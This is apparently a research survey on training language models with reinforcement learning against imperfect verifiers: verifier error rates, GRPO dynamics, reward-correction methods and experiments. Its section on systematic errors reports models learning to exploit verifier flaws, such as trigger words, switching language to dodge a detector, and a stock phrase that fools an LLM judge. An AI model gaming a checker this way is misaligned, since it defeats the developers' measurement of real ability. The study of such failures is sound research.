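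The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. Youden's index is the difference between them, $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. (This $J$ is unrelated to the expected return $J(\theta)$.) A perfect verifier has $J=1$, one that marks at random has $J=0$, and one that is always wrong has $J=-1$. If an otherwise perfect verifier flips each mark with probability $f$, then $J=1-2f$.

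Let $r$ be the correct mark and $\hat r$ the verifier's mark. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is right, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid r]=\text{FPR}+J\,r.$$

The verifier therefore multiplies the true reward by $J$, adds a constant, and adds noise that averages zero around the result.

Real verifiers make different kinds of mistakes. Gupta and Joshi quote measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai et al., 2025). A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its $J$ was about 0.50.

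### From marks to updates

Many developers combine verifiers with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response receives a score relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{\hat r_i-\text{mean}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_n)}.$$

If the verifier accepts three of eight responses, each accepted response scores +1.29 and each rejected one −0.77. These scores replace "return minus baseline" in the REINFORCE formula, so the update makes accepted responses more likely. If all eight get the same mark, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

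Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what verifier errors do to these scores. Let $p$ be the share of wrong responses that the policy gives to a prompt. The verifier accepts a fraction

$$q=(1-p)\,\text{TPR}+p\,\text{FPR}=\text{TPR}-Jp$$

of all responses. Since each mark is 0 or 1, the marks have a standard deviation of $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation are close to $q$ and σ, so the average scores are

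$$\text{right: }\frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{Jp}{\sigma},\qquad \text{wrong: }\frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=-\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves a gap of $J/\sigma$. The constant FPR has dropped out, because the group mean contains it too.

The next step is to see how this gap changes $p$. Treat the policy as a choice between a right and a wrong response, and let $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of a wrong one. The factor $\nabla\log\pi$ is then $1-p$ for a wrong response and $-p$ for a right one. Weighting each by its frequency and its average score gives the expected push on $z$:

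$$p(1-p)\left(-\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}\right)+(1-p)(-p)\,\frac{Jp}{\sigma}=-\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p).$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. With learning rate η, the share of wrong answers therefore follows

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2.$$

Apart from $J$ and the minus sign, everything on the right is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction of learning. If $J$ is above zero, $p$ falls towards 0. If $J$ is zero, $p$ has no tendency to move. If $J$ is below zero, $p$ rises towards 1, and the policy loses the ability it had. If the policy is never right on a prompt, or never wrong, that doesn't change in any of the three cases.

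Rad and colleagues also allow for many right and many wrong ways to answer. This multiplies the speed by a positive factor without changing the direction. It also means that, among the right answers, the methods that are most common at the start displace the others.

### How much slower an imperfect verifier is

Suppose half the answers are wrong and the verifier has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, so $J=0.6$. It accepts $0.9-0.6\times0.5=60\%$ of responses, so $\sigma=\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}\approx0.49$ and the gap is $0.6/0.49\approx1.22$. A perfect verifier would accept half the responses, giving $\sigma=0.5$ and a gap of 2. Learning is therefore about 61% as fast as it would be with a perfect verifier.

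The 61% changes as the policy improves. A perfect verifier then gives nearly every response the same reward, so σ shrinks and the few remaining mistakes get very low scores. The imperfect verifier still rejects a tenth of the right answers, so its σ never falls below 0.3.

| Share of wrong answers | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, imperfect verifier | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
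| 10% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 1.95 | 19% |

By this equation, reducing the wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 1.7 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them to 1% takes about three times as many. Rad and colleagues summarize the effect of noise with a positive $J$ as "rate, not fate", because training with either verifier eventually brings the wrong answers to zero. A developer who stops after a fixed number of steps will still end up with a worse model if the verifier is noisy.

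### The code-generation experiment

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems with unit tests. They treated the test results as correct and flipped them at random, independently for each response. The model generated eight responses per prompt, training lasted 1,410 steps, and they ran each setting five times. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems, measured by the unflipped test results. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

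| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed near $J=0$, as predicted. Rad and colleagues' experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one. The training software may have contributed to the collapse at $J=-0.1$, because it gave no reward to responses that ran past the length limit. If a failing model writes longer responses, this rule adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

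At $J=0.3$, training with a verifier that rejected 70% of right answers worked better than training with one that accepted 70% of wrong answers. Rad and colleagues connect this to the last stage of training, but their equation for that stage would favour the verifier that did worse. In the equation, the error falls as $1/t^2$ when there are no false negatives, as with the verifier that accepted wrong answers, and as $1/t$ when there are some.

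The gap $J/\sigma$ offers a better explanation. With these two verifiers, σ is the same when half the answers are wrong. When most answers are wrong, σ is smaller for the verifier that makes only false negatives, because that verifier rejects nearly everything and so its rewards vary less. For a model that solves 12.8% of problems, the formula makes the gap 2.3 times as large with false negatives as with false positives. In groups of only eight responses, the ratio falls to about 1.25, because 73% of the groups would contain no accepted response with false negatives. If the model solved more than half its problems, the gap would be larger with false positives. False negatives may therefore have done less harm in this experiment because the problems were hard for the model.

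Some verifiers are language models that mark an open-ended response against a rubric, a list of things it should contain. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment from *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) in which negating the rubric lowered the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Incomplete rubrics did much less damage. Gupta and Joshi compare the negated rubric to a verifier with a negative $J$, and the incomplete one to a verifier with a smaller but positive $J$.

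### Why 40% flipped marks can be harmless and 30% ruinous

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained models on 57,000 maths problems and flipped the marks for a random share of the questions. With 40% flipped, which makes $J=0.2$, Qwen-2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for clean marks. With 50% flipped, training failed, as the theory predicts for $J=0$, though some models improve on random rewards through other mechanisms. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, fell to 0% with only 30% flipped, although the theory predicts that $J=0.4$ should only slow training down.

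The equation leaves out the choice of model, which clearly matters. Lv and colleagues suggest that a strong model's wrong answers often contain sound reasoning, so rewarding them by mistake does little harm. Llama did worse than the Qwen models even without marking errors. The equation also describes the average of many small updates to one prompt, whereas a real run takes a limited number of noisy steps, each of which changes the parameters that all prompts share. A model that is rarely right has few correct marks to offset the false ones, and a series of bad updates may destroy the little ability it has.

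How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. Lv and colleagues flipped all the marks for a question together because they expected flips of single responses to have little effect. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) shows that flipping all the marks negates every score in the group. If this happens with probability $f$, a response's average score is $(1-f)A_i-fA_i=(1-2f)A_i$, so each response keeps its place in the ranking on average.

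Plesner and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and measured the average share of unit tests passed on 90 others. The best score was 0.900 with correct rewards, 0.891 when they flipped the rewards for every response in 10% of groups, and 0.864 when they flipped the rewards for 10% of responses individually. GLM4 9B, another open model, showed the same pattern, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

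Dividing by the standard deviation can explain the difference. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct. If the verifier flips all eight marks, they are still identical and every score is zero. If it flips just one, that response scores −2.65 and the other seven score +0.38, although all eight should score the same. As a model improves, more of its groups are entirely correct, so single flips add more noise.

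Flipping more of the groups eventually hurt performance. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the average late score stayed within one percentage point of the clean result with up to 20% of groups flipped, though the uncertainty at 20% ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30%, the score was two points below the clean result. At 40%, the share of problems solved on the first try fell from 81.4% to 75.6%.

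Clipping, the PPO rule that limits how far one update can change a response's probability, also affects how much noise a model tolerates. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping hardly matters when steps are small. With larger steps, it cuts off increases and decreases at different points, so reversing a score no longer exactly reverses the update, as Plesner and colleagues point out. Gupta and Joshi cite *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, by El Mansouri and colleagues (2026), where random flips lowered results by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, in runs without clipping. In a short additional test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

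The same runs had a fixed budget and a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, it adds a pull towards the reference policy's share of wrong answers, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}[p(1-p)]^2-\lambda\,p(1-p)\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right),$$

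where λ is the strength of the penalty. Training now settles where the two terms cancel, and that point depends on $J$. For example, take a reference policy that is wrong half the time and a penalty with λ = η/10. A perfect verifier brings the wrong answers down to 7%, and the verifier with rates of 0.9 and 0.3 brings them down to only 14%. Longer training won't close this difference. When $J$ is negative, the same pull is useful, because it stops the policy from becoming wrong every time.

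### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

So far, every wrong response to a prompt has had the same chance of being accepted. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random, and calls an error systematic if it depends on the question or the response's content. A model can't influence random errors, but it can learn to produce whatever triggers a systematic false positive or avoid whatever triggers a systematic false negative, so the error rates change during training.

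Suppose that 50% of responses are right, 45% are wrong and rejected, and 5% are wrong but contain something that always gets them accepted. The false positive rate is 5/50, or 10%, so $J$ starts at 0.9. Training makes both kinds of accepted response more common. If they grow in proportion until no rejected responses remain, 91% of responses are right and 9% are wrong. The verifier now accepts every response, so all scores are zero and learning stops. The false positive rate is now 100%, and $J$ is 0.

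Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where they could check every answer exactly and then add errors of their choice. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for 500 steps with four responses per question, then tested both models on 500 new questions.

| Verifier's error | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
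| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word typical of sound solutions | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a word typical of a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

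Random verifier errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half its right answers. When the verifier consistently rejected answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and then improved almost as if the verifier were perfect. When it consistently accepted certain kinds of wrong answers, accuracy either stopped rising early or collapsed. The pattern was the same over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

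Even a very high rate of false negatives did not prevent learning if the model could find a way to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, almost all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to add repetitive text that misled the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. If a verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, the model can't avoid the false negatives and learns nothing from those questions.

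### Why one trigger stalls learning and another destroys it

The last two verifiers in the table each accepted any response that contained a particular word. Models trained with the first got more than half their answers right, but those trained with the second got almost none right. Egashira and colleagues examined the responses and found that the models had adopted the style of response in which the word normally appears, rather than just inserting it into their usual solutions. That style was an ordinary worked solution for the first word and, for the second, a format in which the model made up the result instead of calculating it.

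To measure this difference, they defined a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average score, under a perfect verifier, of the responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that these responses are right more often than the others to the same question. They then chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's responses before training, and trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

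| Share of responses with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase with a positive advantage spread along with the right answers, whether it was common or rare at the start. The verifier then accepted every response, and learning stalled. A phrase with a negative advantage also spread if it was common at the start, and the bad method spread with it, but a rare one died out. The rare phrase's disappearance fits the crowding-out effect in the theory of Rad and colleagues, in which the more common of two accepted kinds of response tends to crowd out the other. In that run, the more common kind was solving the problem.

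The four runs don't support Gupta and Joshi's claim that the damage follows the product of frequency and advantage. The products for the last two phrases differ only by a factor of two, yet one model ended at 2% and the other at 89%. It is better to consider frequency and advantage separately, as Egashira and colleagues do.

A verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how well the trained model will perform. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, so its $J$ was higher, but the models trained with it were worse, especially OLMo. It probably trained them to answer consistently too high or too low, whereas the two-sided verifier's accepted range had the right answer in the middle.

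How reliably a trigger works also matters. The word that made both models collapse when it always worked did not cause a full collapse when it worked 80% of the time. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it, because a trick that fails half the time earns less reward than a method that solves most of the problems. Training was then only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

The same verifier can also affect models differently. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never produced the most harmful word, so that flaw did not affect it. Accepting near misses only stalled the other models, but it made this one collapse unless the tolerance was tiny. This model could already get close to the right answer, so the verifier gave it little incentive to get the answer exactly right.

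The researchers designed the simple errors in these experiments, but models also exploit flaws in real verifiers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025), a judging model approved responses that merely sounded like the start of an argument. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94.26% of its outputs were a single stock phrase. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how well it resists this kind of exploitation. In its tests, every verifier that writes out its judgement accepted wrong answers with meaningless text added.

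Systematic false positives do not always lead to exploitation. Gupta and Joshi also review training on programming problems with incomplete unit tests. The flawed tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.20 points, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The model already wrote these faulty programs before training and apparently did not learn to write more of them.

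If an exact but expensive verifier is available, using it occasionally can help. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed verifier with an exact one at regular intervals. For the verifier errors that had stalled learning, using the exact verifier in one step out of ten recovered most of the lost accuracy. For the error that had caused collapse, one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and it took one in two to prevent it. In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but combined it with correct working. The flawed verifier then accepted every response and so provided no learning signal, which meant the models learned only from the exact steps.

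## Correcting a reward whose error rates are known

If a developer knows how often a scorer makes each kind of mistake, they can replace its scores with values that equal the true reward on average. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li do this for any reward with a finite number of levels, assuming that the chance of each mistake depends only on the true reward. Later work applies the same idea to language models trained with GRPO.

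### Inverting the table of confusions

Let $c_{jk}$ be the chance that the scorer reports level $R_k$ when the true reward is $R_j$. These chances form a table $C$, called the confusion matrix. If each report $R_k$ earns a substitute reward $\tilde R_k$, a step whose true reward is $R_j$ earns $\sum_k c_{jk}\tilde R_k$ on average. Setting this equal to $R_j$ for every level gives

$$C\tilde R=R,\qquad \tilde R=C^{-1}R.$$

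For example, suppose a robot gets a reward of 0 for missing a cube, 1 for touching it and 2 for lifting it. Its sensor always reports misses correctly, but it reports 20% of touches as lifts and 40% of lifts as touches. The substitute rewards, $\tilde R_1$ for a reported touch and $\tilde R_2$ for a reported lift, must satisfy $0.8\tilde R_1+0.2\tilde R_2=1$ and $0.4\tilde R_1+0.6\tilde R_2=2$, so $\tilde R_1=0.5$ and $\tilde R_2=3$.

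The correction changes which policy training favours here. A cautious grip always touches the cube, while a risky one lifts it 60% of the time and otherwise misses. Their true average rewards are 1 and 1.2, but the sensor's reports average 1.2 and 0.96, so training on the raw reports would favour the cautious grip. The substitute rewards restore the averages to 1 and 1.2, so training on them would favour the risky grip.

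The method fails if $C$ has no inverse, for example when two true levels produce the same pattern of reports. For a continuous reward, Wang, Liu and Li divide the range into intervals and use their midpoints. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but leave more confusion rates to estimate.

For a verifier that marks responses 0 or 1, the average mark is $\text{FPR}+Jr$, where $J$ is Youden's index. Solving for $r$ gives the substitute

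$$\tilde r=\frac{\hat r-\text{FPR}}{J}.$$

With a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.1, $J$ is 0.6. An accepted response gets a reward of $0.7/0.6=1.167$, and a rejected one gets $-0.3/0.6=-0.5$. The average reward is therefore $0.9\times1.167-0.1\times0.5=1$ for a correct response and $0.3\times1.167-0.7\times0.5=0$ for an incorrect one.

Dividing by $J$ also magnifies the noise. The variance of the substitute is $\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})/J^2$ for a right response and $\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})/J^2$ for a wrong one. If the two error rates are equal, these are the same:

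| Each error rate | $J$ | Substitute if accepted | Substitute if rejected | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |
| 49% | 0.02 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 |

Wang, Liu and Li prove that Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, still converges to the best policy when trained on substitute rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed grows by a factor of $1/\det(C)^2$. For binary marks the determinant is $J$, so the factor is about 2.8 at $J=0.6$ and 100 at $J=0.1$. They also suggest mixing the raw and substitute rewards, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

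The correction also works with a known negative $J$. If the verifier with $J=0.6$ had its two outputs swapped, its false positive rate would be 0.7, its true positive rate 0.1 and its $J$ −0.6. The formula would then give −0.5 for an accepted response and 1.167 for a rejected one, with the same variance as before. Near $J=0$, however, a small error in the estimated rates can reverse the sign of the estimated $J$, which trains the policy to give incorrect responses.

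### What correction adds if noise only rescales the gradient

Binary marks behave differently from the robot's three levels. GRPO compares each response with the mean of its group, and with the substitute rewards this difference is

$$\tilde r_i-\text{mean}(\tilde r)=\frac{1}{J}\bigl(\hat r_i-\text{mean}(\hat r)\bigr).$$

The correction only multiplies every score in the group by $1/J$, so the signal and the noise grow by the same factor. If the update contains no other terms, multiplying the learning rate by $1/J$ would have the same effect.

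*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) derives two corrections. The backward correction replaces the noisy reward with an unbiased substitute and requires both error rates. The forward correction reweights the $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ terms so that the average update points in the right direction, and requires only the false negative rate (FNR).

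One error rate can be enough if accepted responses get the weight FNR and rejected ones get $\text{FNR}-1$, which are 0.1 and −0.9 for the example verifier. A right response then averages $0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0$, and a wrong one averages $0.3\times0.1-0.7\times0.9=-0.6$, or $-J$. The average weight is therefore $J(r-1)$, which gives $J$ times the true gradient because the constant $-J$ has no effect on average. The weights cannot become very large because nothing is divided by $J$. Cai and colleagues found that their forward correction stayed stable under heavier noise than the backward one. But without the false positive rate, we can't tell whether $J$ is negative.

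These weights are the observed mark minus the true positive rate, which is a constant baseline. Any other pair of weights is also a multiple of the mark plus a constant. So if every prompt has the same pair of error rates, no such correction can change the direction of the average reward gradient, except to reverse it.

When the update also contains a penalty for leaving the reference policy, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Correcting the reward therefore has a lasting effect. This effect is easiest to calculate for Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a right response by $e^{1/\lambda}$ if the marks are correct and by $e^{J/\lambda}$ if they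 are noisy. If the reference policy is right half the time and λ = 0.5, the best policy is right 88% of the time with correct marks but 77% with noisy marks at $J=0.6$. Dividing the noisy reward by $J$ restores the 88%.

For Dr. GRPO with a single pair of rates, a developer could get the same updates from uncorrected marks by reducing the penalty to $J\lambda$ and dividing the learning rate by $J$. The correction therefore lets the developer set these two values from a measurement of the verifier instead of by trial and error. If the rates varied between prompts, the correction could also keep prompts with unreliable marks from having too little influence. El Mansouri and colleagues allow the rates to vary in their theory, but their experiments use one pair for all prompts.

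Adding computation doesn't necessarily remove the need for a correction. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports experiments with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. Noisy marks still reduced accuracy when the models generated many more responses per prompt. Extra responses make the gradient estimate more precise, but they don't change the factor $J$ or the balance between the reward and a penalty.

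In tasks with many steps, a scorer that sometimes gives false rewards can also favour longer episodes, because its false positive rate adds a constant offset to the average reward at each step. The substitute reward subtracts this offset. Wang, Liu and Li tested their method on five Atari games, using a confusion matrix estimated during training. It raised PPO's average score by 84.6% when 10% of the rewards were wrong, and by 80.8% when 30% were wrong.

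### Why group normalization cancels the correction

Ordinary GRPO divides the centred marks by their standard deviation. Correcting the marks first multiplies the centred marks by $1/J$ and their standard deviation by $1/|J|$, so the correction has no effect unless $J$ is negative, in which case it flips the sign of each advantage.

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues avoid this by applying their corrections after the normalization. El Mansouri and colleagues correct the marks first but then divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the *true* marks would have. They estimate its square by taking the variance of the substitutes and subtracting the part that comes from the verifier's errors:

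$$Z=\text{Var}(\tilde r)-\frac{\bar r\,\text{FNR}(1-\text{FNR})+(1-\bar r)\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{J^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average substitute in the group. For the example verifier and a policy that is right half the time, this gives $0.667-0.417=0.25$ in a large group, which is the variance of the true marks. The gap between the average scores of right and wrong responses then returns from 1.22 to 2, as with a perfect verifier.

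The estimate is less reliable in small groups. With eight responses and the same verifier, $Z$ is negative whenever the verifier accepts only one or two of them. El Mansouri and colleagues replace low values with a small positive number. This number must not be too close to zero, because dividing by it would then give these groups very large scores.

### Estimating the error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues measured the rates on 20% of their training problems, for which they had correct answers. They altered half of the answers, by changing numbers in the maths solutions or adding bugs to the programs, and counted how often the checker rejected a right answer or accepted a wrong one. To estimate $J$ to within a relative error δ, with a probability of failure of at most η, it is enough to have

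$$m\ge\frac{2}{\delta^2J^2}\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

labelled answers of each kind. An error of at most 20% with 95% confidence takes about 610 right and 610 wrong answers at $J=0.6$, but about 22,000 of each at $J=0.1$.

For GSM8K they had 747 of each, which guarantees the estimate of $J$ to within 0.108. For one of their checkers, with an estimated $J$ of 0.46, that is a relative error of up to 23.5%. The guarantee is cautious, because the standard error of that estimate is only about 0.023. An error in $J$ also does limited harm in Dr. GRPO, where it makes the reward part of the update somewhat too large or too small.

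The choice of wrong answers used to measure the false positive rate is probably a bigger problem than their number. A model's own mistakes may look more convincing than a correct solution with one number changed, in which case the measured rate would be too low. The error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements, made outside reinforcement learning, of a verifier that judges without a reference answer. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

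Cai and colleagues update their estimate of the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected (about 10% of them, according to Gupta and Joshi). If the checker accepts 500 of 1,000 answers and the rechecks suggest that 50 of the 500 rejected answers are right, the estimated rate is 50/550, or 9%. This assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that the small model's verdicts are correct.

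Wang, Liu and Li estimate the error rates without correct answers. They collect repeated rewards for the same state and action, combine them into an estimate of the true reward, and count how often the individual rewards differ from it. The true reward must be fixed, or its own variation would look like error. The errors must also vary between repetitions, so the method wouldn't work for a rule-based checker, which gives the same answer the same mark every time.

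### Gains with artificial and real errors

El Mansouri and colleagues tested their correction with known error rates by flipping correct marks at random. The table shows the accuracy of two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, after training on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO.

| FPR, FNR | $J$ | Qwen, uncorrected | Qwen, corrected | Llama, uncorrected | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
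| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction helped in every setting. It recovered about half of Qwen's loss at $J=0.3$ and less than a third at $J=0.1$, which makes sense because it restores the average reward but not the precision of correct marks. With less noise, the corrected Llama runs beat the run with correct marks by up to five points, which an unbiased reward can't explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regularizer. Wang, Liu and Li, who saw something similar, suspected that the added noise made their agents explore more. Differences between runs may also have contributed.

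On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the benefit depended on the model. With error rates of 0.3 and 0.4, noise reduced Qwen3-4B's score from 52.2% to 24.9%, and the correction raised it to 31.6%. Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points from the same noise and gained 0.5 points from the correction.

El Mansouri and colleagues then used three existing reward models instead of artificial errors, converting the models' scores to right-or-wrong marks. They estimated the error rates as described above and again used Dr. GRPO. APPS is a set of programming problems.

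| Task | Checker | Estimated FPR, FNR | Model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216, 0.324 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020, 0.392 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.53, 0.233 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

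Without correction, both models did worse with AceMath than with the other maths checker, although AceMath had the higher estimated $J$ (0.59 against 0.46). Evidently, two error rates measured on altered answers don't fully describe how a checker behaves in training.

Another comparison by El Mansouri and colleagues gives an idea of how much results varied between runs. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with ordinary GRPO, once with no correction, once with the substitute rewards but the usual normalization, and once with the substitutes and $Z$. With the first maths checker, the accuracies were 76.5%, 72.8% and 79.1%. The usual normalization cancels the substitution, so the first two runs should have had the same expected accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop to 72.8% as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary, but if nothing else differed between the runs, the drop is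 due to chance. It is also larger than the gain from the full correction. With AceMath, the accuracies were 72.4%, 73.1% and 75.2%. The gains are all in the same direction, which is some evidence for the method, but their sizes are uncertain.

The results of Cai and colleagues follow a similar pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when artificial false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. In one case, uncorrected noise also damaged other abilities, lowering Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9.

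The structure of artificial errors seems to matter little. In *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026), a noise-correction baseline reached 72.4% accuracy with symmetric errors, 71.6% when errors depended on confidence, and 71.3% when two verifiers made correlated errors.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The corrections did much worse when the answer key was wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with wrong answers in the key, which the same model had produced. An earlier study had treated all the answers in these data as wrong and found that they did little harm. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data with GPT-5 Pro, with a second model as judge, and by hand. They removed 16.4% of the problems, mostly because the supposedly wrong answer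 was right. On the remaining 12,769 problems, the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained with wrong answers than when trained with correct ones.

They then made half of the keys wrong and gave the forward correction the true noise rates. Neither this correction nor any of four other modified algorithms beat uncorrected GRPO by more than two points on all the benchmarks, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys.

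All these corrections assume that a right answer has the same chance of rejection on every question, and likewise for the acceptance of a wrong one. A wrong key breaks this assumption, because it rejects every right answer to its question and accepts one particular wrong answer. Suppose half the keys are wrong, and half of the model's wrong answers to those questions match the key. Over all questions, the false negative rate is 0.5, the false positive rate is 0.25 and $J$ is 0.25. The backward formula gives 3 for an accepted answer and −1 for a rejected one:

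| | Right answer | Wrong answer that matches a wrong key | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with a correct key | 3 | – | −1 |
| Question with a wrong key | −1 | 3 | −1 |

Averaged over all questions, the corrected reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as intended. But GRPO compares answers only within a question, and on every question with a wrong key, the wrong answer still gets the highest reward. This error repeats each time the question comes up, so it doesn't average out over training. A better correction would require knowing which keys are wrong, and a developer who knew that could remove those questions instead.

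Answer keys drawn from the model's own mistakes are easy for it to match, because it already tends to give those answers. When every key was wrong in this way, the average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys, and the model's outputs became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The trained model solved more problems than the untrained model when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given several. Using random numbers as keys did more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's.

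Verifier errors can cluster by question even when the answer key is correct. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures in groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5. By a standard formula for clustered samples, eight verdicts with this correlation give about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Differences in difficulty between questions may explain some of the correlation.

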